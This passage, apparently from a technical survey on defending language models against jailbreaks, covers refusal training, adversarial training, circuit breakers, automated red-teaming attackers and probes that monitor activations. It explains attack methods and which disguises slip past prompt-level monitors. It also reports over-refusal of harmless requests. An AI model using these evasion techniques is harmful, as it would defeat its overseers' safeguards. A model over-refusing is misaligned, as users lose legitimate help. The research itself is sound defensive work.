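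The o1 system card compares o1, which OpenAI trained in this way, with GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests, standard set | 99% | 100% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests, harder set | 71.3% | 92% |
| Safe responses in toxic real conversations | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests with images | 99% | 96% |
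| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 was safer and more willing to help. With images, its safety score fell by three points, but it stopped refusing half of all harmless requests, which most operators would consider a very good trade. OpenAI also reported large gains on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, where it tested each model against the most effective 10% of techniques for each prompt. But o1 is a different model with much stronger reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety training. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also pointed out that the tested jailbreaks were designed for models that did not reason about a policy. He expected new ones to target the reasoning itself.

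The method transfers less well to small models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had larger reasoning models write the policy-based reasoning and trained smaller ones on it. A bigger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. A poor teacher could also lower a student's scores on general tests, by 48% to 57% when a 14-billion-parameter student was trained on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

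The students also remained inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight answers to each harmful request. A significant share of the requests that had produced a harmful answer on the first attempt produced a safe one more than half the time. The harmful answers still contained the new style of reasoning, but the model's internal state at the end of them was closer to that of the original, untrained student. Based on this, they built a defence that generates eight answers and returns the one whose internal state is least similar to the original model's. It reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. They describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, though their results show falls of 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge. The operator also has to generate eight answers to each request and run a second model.

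### Safe completions and dual-use requests

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still had the model either answer or refuse. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that this can work badly for dual-use requests. They asked o3, a successor to o1, for the electrical details of setting off a firework composition remotely. When the wording was neutral and technical, o3 treated the request as a calculation and answered in full. When the wording sounded a little more suspicious, it recalled the weapons policy and refused, although both versions asked for the same information. The model could reason well about its rules, but the rules had led it to focus on what the user seemed to intend.

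For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the training rewards. The supervised stage works much as before, except that the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the answer's safety s and another its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the model receives

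$$r=h\cdot s$$

Help can be direct or indirect, so an explained refusal that points to a legitimate source can score well. With invented scores for a dual-use request, the formula gives:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
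| Overview with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The general overview scores highest, but only because the grader marked the last answer down for its borderline detail. If the grader had given that answer a safety score of 0.7, the answer would have earned 0.63, and training would have pushed the model towards including such details. The training therefore depends heavily on how well the safety grader recognises a dangerous detail in a useful answer.

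OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to match. The model now has to judge whether its answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. A question about how car thieves work now gets a broad overview of commonly known methods. If the user states a harmful purpose, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be permitted. When given the neutral firework request, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

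Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. They also made a fairer comparison by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. In this comparison, safety improved mainly on dual-use prompts, and the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. However, a flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale and any safety advice gets a higher one, so a model trained to add advice was almost certain to improve.

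A trial with human reviewers is more convincing, because the reviewers used their own judgement and did not see OpenAI's policy. They compared the matched models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%.

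The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. An ordinary attack success rate would not show this improvement, because it counts a vague unsafe answer the same as a detailed one. However, none of these prompts came from an attacker adapting to the new training, so the results are better evidence about ambiguous requests than about determined jailbreaking.

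### Refusals in current models

A user of a commercial service interacts with the model and its outside classifiers together, so published refusal figures often measure their combined effect. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. It tests proprietary models through their companies' own services but runs open-weight models locally without classifiers. This reasonably reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but it is a poor way to compare training methods. The index also covers only harmful requests with no legitimate use, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles dual-use requests.

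OpenAI does test its models on their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, and it trains partly on attacks that other models generate. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

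OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how far such gains extend to unfamiliar attacks. Attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed tests specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. If OpenAI built the cybersecurity set in the same way, the gap between 59% and 91.5% overstates the progress somewhat. But half the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI also tested Astra against separate attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, even though these attackers were quite different from those used in training.

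That is good evidence of generalisation, but all the attackers were OpenAI's own. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* had found that combined attack techniques can defeat a model that resists each one separately, and there are far more combinations than any training set can include. OpenAI also relies on classifiers around Astra to make jailbreaks much harder.

Over-refusal has become less of a problem in the models themselves. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports safe responses to a high proportion of single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's tests of its general usage policy. At the time, classifiers outside the model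 were blocking most biology questions sent to Fable 5, so those refusals did not come from the model's training.

Newer models aren't better in every respect. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. It was also slightly more susceptible when someone else had written the start of its answer, a weakness Qi and colleagues had measured two years earlier. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on some of Anthropic's tests and worse on others. Mythos 5 had handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models, and Anthropic corrected much of this by changing the system prompt of its own chat service. The bank's assistant has a different system prompt, so it would not get that correction automatically.

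All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the weights, because anyone who holds them can train the refusals away.

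## Adversarial training and disruption of harmful representations

Refusal training of the kind described so far relies on prompts prepared in advance, so a model can learn to refuse those and still fail against a new attack. Adversarial training repeatedly generates attacks against the current model and trains it to withstand them. The method comes from image recognition, and Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, count it among the few defences that have proved reliable over the past decade. Adversarial training was harder to apply to language models. Jain and colleagues got poor results from a simple version in 2023, and stronger versions needed a great deal of computing power.

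### The two-level problem

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard formula for adversarial training. With a second term to preserve ordinary ability, it becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(u),v\big)\Big]$$

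Here f is the model, θ its weights, x a harmful request and y the refusal it should receive. The attacker changes the request by δ, chosen from the set T(x) of permitted changes. An ordinary request is u, and a good answer to it is v. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give the desired answer, and 𝔼 is an average over the training examples. The inner step searches for the change that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The search has to continue throughout training because each adjustment can make earlier attacks obsolete.

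Attacks on language models usually aim at a particular harmful answer, ŷ. The inner search therefore looks for the δ that makes ŷ most likely, and the outer step minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(v\mid u)$$

The first term rewards the model for refusing under attack, the second for making the harmful answer less likely, and the third for answering ordinary requests well. Without the third term, the model could score well by refusing every request.

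The inner search is fairly easy for images because pixel values are close to continuous. The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, shows how to adjust every pixel at once, and a few small steps are often enough. Text can't be changed in such small steps because tokens are discrete, and no token is slightly closer to "dog" than "cat" is. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. The usual search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps and then tests them. According to *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used benchmark of attacks and refusals, GCG needs about 20 minutes on one A100 chip to produce one string against a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 10,000 strings would take 139 days, and many of them might stop working as training changed the weights.

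### A maintained pool of attack strings

R2D2, a defence that *HarmBench* also introduced, saves time by reusing its attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 attack strings. At each training step it draws eight of them, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model's weights using three terms much like those above. Over 500 steps it returns to each place in the pool about 22 times on average, so the strings are updated as the model changes. Every 50 steps it also resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

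Training Mistral 7B this way still took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against the chat version of Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust open models of the time. The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned version scored 6.5. R2D2 improved robustness to every attack tested, but helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR's readable prompts.

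### Perturbing word embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so Xhonneux and colleagues attack them directly instead of searching for words. Starting from the embeddings of a harmful request, the software repeatedly applies

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

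where α is the step size and ∇ is the gradient. It keeps the change to each token's embedding below a limit ε. Ten such steps take 20 passes through the model, whereas R2D2 needs 2,570 to produce one attack. For Mistral on one A100, updating the weights on a batch of examples took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes.

The altered embeddings usually match no real words, so nobody could type such an attack into a chat window. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training models to resist these attacks also protects them against attacks in real text. They trained five open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, another automatic attack. Their first method, CAT, uses the three terms above. Their second, CAPO, replaces the third term with a comparison between the model's answers and those of the original model, which discourages it from drifting towards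 refusing everything.

CAT made all the models more robust on average, with some loss of ability. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr trained with CAT and 40% of the time against the R2D2 model, but it still often succeeded against Mistral and Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main test, but the test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma the same way without adversarial perturbations, its robustness did not improve, so the gain came from the perturbations.

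The perturbation limit ε must be chosen carefully, because larger perturbations made the model more robust but less useful. Later work has tried to improve this tradeoff. *MixAT* (2025) adds some attacks made of real tokens to the embedding attacks, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this keeps the running time comparable. The 2026 paper also describes evidence that training on short attack strings protects against much longer ones, with the length covered growing as the square of the training length.

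### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training makes the same kind of change deeper in the model. Stephen Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version in 2024, in which the perturbation simply makes the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aim for a specific harmful answer instead. If f turns the text into activations and g turns those activations into an answer, the two steps are

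$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\hat y\big),\qquad \min_\theta L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),y\big)$$

Later layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings, so Sheshadri and colleagues expected perturbing them to affect the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour more directly. They perturbed four layers spread through the model, only at the prompt's token positions, and also trained on ordinary conversations. The untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

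For Llama 3 8B, they compared the original model, ordinary refusal training, and refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and activations:

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With both kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Exam questions correct (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
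| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement in the second and third rows, but it made PAIR more successful. Adding both kinds of attack then improved all three results but lowered the score on the exam questions by about two and a half points. The table doesn't show how much each kind of attack contributed. On Llama 2, where Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding attacks alone, adding the activation attacks gave the best average robustness. It also raised the share of harmless requests answered from 94.4% to 96.2%, close to the original model's 97.6%.

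They estimate that the judge wrongly counted many failed attacks as successes, in some cases more than half, so the true success rates may be lower. Manual testing still found jailbreaks that worked on the defended Llama 3.

Training with both kinds of attack used about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as many. Counting passes exaggerates the saving, because a chip can run many of GCG's passes at once. R2D2 used about 36 times as many chip-hours as the combined method. That is still a large difference for a small laboratory, since each of the runs that used less compute fitted on one chip and finished within 12 hours.

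### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not train the model on attacks. Whatever jailbreak is used, the model must represent the harmful content to write it. The method therefore changes those representations so that the model can no longer use them to continue the harmful answer.

The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. It passes examples of harmful content, s, and harmless content, r, through both versions and compares the activations h at chosen layers:

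$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(s),h_{\text{new}}(s))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\big\|h_{\text{orig}}(r)-h_{\text{new}}(r)\big\|_2$$

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, regardless of length. In two dimensions, suppose the original activations for a harmful sentence are (3, 4):

| New activations | Cosine | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
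| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Doubling the activations' length does not change the rerouting loss, but rotating them by 90 degrees reduces it to zero. Rotating them further has no additional effect on the loss. The retain loss measures Euclidean distance, so if the activations for a harmless sentence moved from (1, 2) to (4, 6), the loss would be 5. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses.

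The harmless set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest's prompts. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues also included refusals so that the model would keep its ability to refuse. They deleted the requests from some harmful examples and left only the answers. Otherwise the requests might have triggered Llama 3's refusal representations, and the training would have altered those instead of the harmful ones.

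The table shows how often the models complied with HarmBench's harmful requests. The R2D2 model also comes from Mistral 7B.

| Test | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attack supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
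| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 did slightly better than the circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained on, but much worse against most other attacks. The circuit breakers lowered MT-Bench scores by less than 1%. They also interrupted answers that an attacker had already started, where ordinary refusal training is weakest.

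The method raised the refusal rate on WildChat conversations from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Llama 3's increase of four percentage points is about ten times what Anthropic reported for its first classifiers, and a large service would probably find it unacceptable. Training only on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other kinds of harm than training on a broad category such as illegal activities. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

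In independent tests by Schwinn and Geisler, a stronger version of the embedding attack succeeded every time against both published circuit-breaker models and against three models without circuit breakers. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so the result matters mainly to developers who publish their weights. But Schwinn and Geisler also mention that other testers were getting past the circuit breakers with hand-written jailbreaks, which anyone can use. The original figures are therefore better read as results against the attacks originally tested than as a measure of how hard the models are to break.

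A newer method uses activations in almost the opposite way. Activation consistency training teaches a model to process a disguised request much as it would process the plain one, so that it refuses both. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports these success rates for fixed attack templates on requests held out of training:

| Model | Before | After |
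|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% |

The improvement for GPT-OSS-20B is small enough that chance could explain some of it. The method also depends on the model already refusing the plain request, since otherwise there is little to copy.

### Model size and the cost of defence

These experiments all used fairly small models, but larger models may not be safer. *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness varied much more between families than within them, which suggests that training matters more than size.

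Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, studied the question more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Most of their models were classifiers, for which a successful attack is easy to define as one that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size, and on a task about word length, model size made no difference.

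Some of this variation is due to chance. FAR.AI's earlier report, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, found that random differences between training runs could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 did refuse harmful requests more reliably under attack, but those models had already received safety training.

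Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and clean text. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation in total because each round required more. A larger model would therefore help a developer who has few attack examples, such as ones written by paid testers, more than one who is short of computing power.

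Howe and colleagues then compared the costs of attack and defence. For a model of fixed size, the computation A that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate grew with the computation D spent on adversarial training roughly as

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If s were 0.5, using four times as much computation for training would only double the computation an attacker needs. Gleave (2024) also said in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the project's earlier results, that defence required orders of magnitude more computation than attack. However, the developer has to do the training only once, while these attackers had to search separately for each text they wanted the classifier to misread. The developer would lose much of that advantage if one attack string worked on many requests.

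Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it, but no model in the study had reached that point. Howe and colleagues used GCG to generate their training attacks, and they suggest that attacks on activations, which need less compute, might help the defender. The results apply most directly to guard models, which are classifiers themselves. They are weaker evidence about how a large chatbot will respond to persuasive jailbreaks in ordinary prose.

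### Overfitting to the training attacks

A model can reduce its training loss by learning what the attacks look like, without learning to recognise harmful requests in general. This is why PAIR still succeeded about 60% of the time against R2D2 in Zou and colleagues' tests. The position of an attack string can also matter. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against strings at the end of a text. The larger classifiers also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, but none reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

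Adversarial training can also teach a model to refuse requests because of how they are phrased. R2D2's harmful training examples were mostly blunt commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely. It was also more willing to answer harmful requests when they were polite. Standard ability tests had missed the refusals of harmless requests because they omitted chat formatting, without which the model refused far less often. Developers should therefore test safety and usefulness with the same chat formatting, and include harmless requests written in the style of the harmful training examples.

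People can write only so many attacks, so developers have begun training models to produce more varied ones. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together by reinforcement learning, and the attacker sees the defender's reply after each message. The attacker gets some training beforehand because, if the defender blocked almost every early attempt, the attacker would have too few successes to learn from and the defender would face only weak attacks.

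OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. It described automated attackers for its browser agent in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The following year, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, described an attacker trained with about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. Each round works like this:

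1. The software chooses a task, a defender model and a place where an outsider could realistically insert text.
2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data elsewhere.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, observes the responses and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, which earn no reward.
5. The defender carries on with the task, with the attack in place.
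6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The reward for finishing the task, like the third term in the earlier formula, discourages the defender from refusing everything. Wallace and colleagues also train several different defenders at once, so that GPT-Red learns to look for each defender's weaknesses instead of memorising those of one.

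OpenAI then used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), an announcement of the same work, reports that GPT-Red had found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers in the same test. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of such attacks, the model failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

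The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training attacks, although the test used unfamiliar tasks. An attacker trained from scratch against GPT-5.6 might well do better. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one type of attack that worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that this attack's success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%".

These results also provide little evidence about harmful requests from the user, because OpenAI's published tests of GPT-Red mainly concern prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on the cybersecurity jailbreaks described earlier, so a builder can't infer resistance to jailbreaks from resistance to prompt injection.

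## Monitoring the model's activations and reasoning

Even a well-trained model will sometimes comply with a jailbreak, and a company that hosts the model can look inside it for signs of this. A disguised request that gets past an outside filter helps the attacker only if the main model can still interpret it, so the model's activations often contain information about the harmful content that is hard to find in the text. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (2026) reports that simple classifiers recognised harmful prompts from the activations with up to 99% accuracy before the answer began, even when the model went on to comply. That figure is a best case, and Fomin's probes did much worse on datasets they had not been trained on.

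### Gradient-based detection

Some early detectors used gradients instead of activations. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, calculated how a model's weights would have to change to make it answer a prompt with "Sure". They expected these changes to be similar for different harmful prompts, and to look different for harmless ones. The method works like this:

1. The developer pairs two harmful and two harmless prompts with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for each pair.
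2. The software cuts the gradients into rows and columns, about 2.5 million of them for Llama 2 7B. It keeps those that point in similar directions for the harmful prompts but not for the harmless ones.
3. For each new prompt, it computes the same rows and columns and averages their cosine similarity to the harmful examples.
4. It flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

On ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a chatbot, GradSafe caught 67% of the unsafe prompts, and 75% of its flags were correct. Llama Guard's flags were about as accurate, but it caught only 40% of the unsafe prompts, even though Meta had trained it on roughly 10,000 examples. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the tradeoff between catching unsafe prompts and avoiding false flags across all thresholds, was 0.755 for GradSafe and 0.635 for Llama Guard. On XSTest the scores were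 closer, at 0.936 for GradSafe and 0.889 for Llama Guard. GradSafe's drawback is that it computes a gradient, which requires a backward pass through the model that ordinary text generation does not need.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, measured how easily a small change to the prompt turns compliance into refusal. They define the refusal loss of a prompt x as

$$\phi(x)=1-p(x)$$

where p is the probability that the model refuses. Since a model's answers vary, the software samples N answers and counts the refusals. If more than half are refusals, it rejects the prompt. Otherwise it shifts the prompt's embeddings slightly in P random directions, samples N more answers for each, and estimates how steeply the loss changes. It rejects the prompt if the slope is too steep. Jailbreaks tended to have steeper slopes than harmless prompts, which fits the brittleness that SmoothLLM exploits.

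Gradient Cuff reduced the average success rate of six attacks on Vicuna from 76.7% to 25.7%. But it needs up to N(P + 1) answers per prompt, where N is the number of samples and P the number of directions, so ten of each would take 110 answers. The operator also chooses what share of harmless prompts to refuse. Hu and colleagues' example of 5% is about 13 times the rate Anthropic reported for its first classifiers.

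### The refusal direction and SafeDecoding

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of a model's activity that produces refusals. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the average activations:

$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

H is the harmful set, B the harmless set, and h(x) the activations at one layer and one token position just after the instruction. The researchers calculated the direction r for every layer and several positions, then kept the version that controlled refusals best with the least effect on other behaviour. Adding it to the activations of 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that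 yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) qualifies this result. It compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model cannot do, and finds a distinct direction for each. But steering the model along any of these directions produced much the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

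Adding a refusal direction to every request would make a model useless, so a defence has to be more selective. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, observed that words which open a refusal often remained among the most likely first tokens even when a jailbreak succeeded. They collected a model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. For each of the first two tokens of an answer, SafeDecoding considers only tokens that both models rank highly and scores them as

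$$P(x)=p(x)+\alpha\,[p'(x)-p(x)]$$

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the fine-tuned copy's, and α is 3. It then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the copy gives them 0.45 and 0.3. The scores are 0.15 for "Sure" and 0.7 for "Sorry", so a refusal goes from a sixth as likely as compliance to nearly five times as likely. On a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, and the probabilities barely change.

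Across six attacks on Vicuna, the average success rate fell from about 83% to 4%. Generation took only 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2, because the software switches back to the original model after two tokens. MT-Bench scores fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

These success rates may be too low, because Xu and colleagues counted any answer containing a standard refusal phrase as a refusal. They also found that in 31 of 250 answers the model refused at first and then complied. They call such cases rare, but 12% is a lot for a safeguard. A defence that acts on only two tokens can't correct what the model writes afterwards.

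### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The refusal direction is also a poor basis for a detector. A successful jailbreak prevents refusal, so a weak refusal signal can mean either that the request is harmless or that the attack is working.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) looks for a signal of harm that is distinct from the signal of refusal. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the instruction, clustered by whether the model would refuse. The researchers then gave models harmless instructions and asked whether each could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally did not.

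Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact, so the researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, on the harm signal. They report that it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks using Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harm signal also changed little when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

Other jailbreaks hide the harm signal too, at least in the prompt. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in two open models, first in the prompt and then during the answer. For successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern was:

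| Disguise | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording by PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A check on the prompt's activations could therefore miss the second and third kinds of attack. The signals returned while the model was writing the harmful answer, but too late to produce a refusal. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the models to link the two signals, which reduced average attack success to less than a quarter of its original level. A monitor can use the same information without changing the model if it runs throughout the answer.

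### How a linear probe works

Cunningham and colleagues built such a monitor from a linear probe. At each token t, the probe computes a score called a logit and converts it into a probability of harm:

$$z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

ψ is the list of activations at that token, joined together from all the model's layers. W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and higher logits mean that harm is more likely.

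A single odd token can produce a very high logit in a harmless conversation. During training, the probe therefore averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one token in a 16-token window scores +8 and the other fifteen score −2. The average is (8 − 30)/16 = −1.375, which corresponds to a probability of 0.20, while the +8 token alone would give more than 0.99. Sixteen tokens that each score +2 give a probability of 0.88, so steady moderate evidence counts for more than one spike. A window of about 16 tokens worked best in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, and shorter or much longer windows let more attacks through. In live use, the software keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

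### Training on whole exchanges

The training data has one label for each exchange, but the probe must score every token. When two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only the first later turns harmful, an ordinary loss function trains the probe to score the opening as harmful in the first and harmless in the second. It therefore penalises a correct score whenever harm comes later. If the two kinds of exchange are equally common, the loss on the opening is lowest when the probe gives it a 0.5 probability of being harmful, even though it is harmless in both.

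Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

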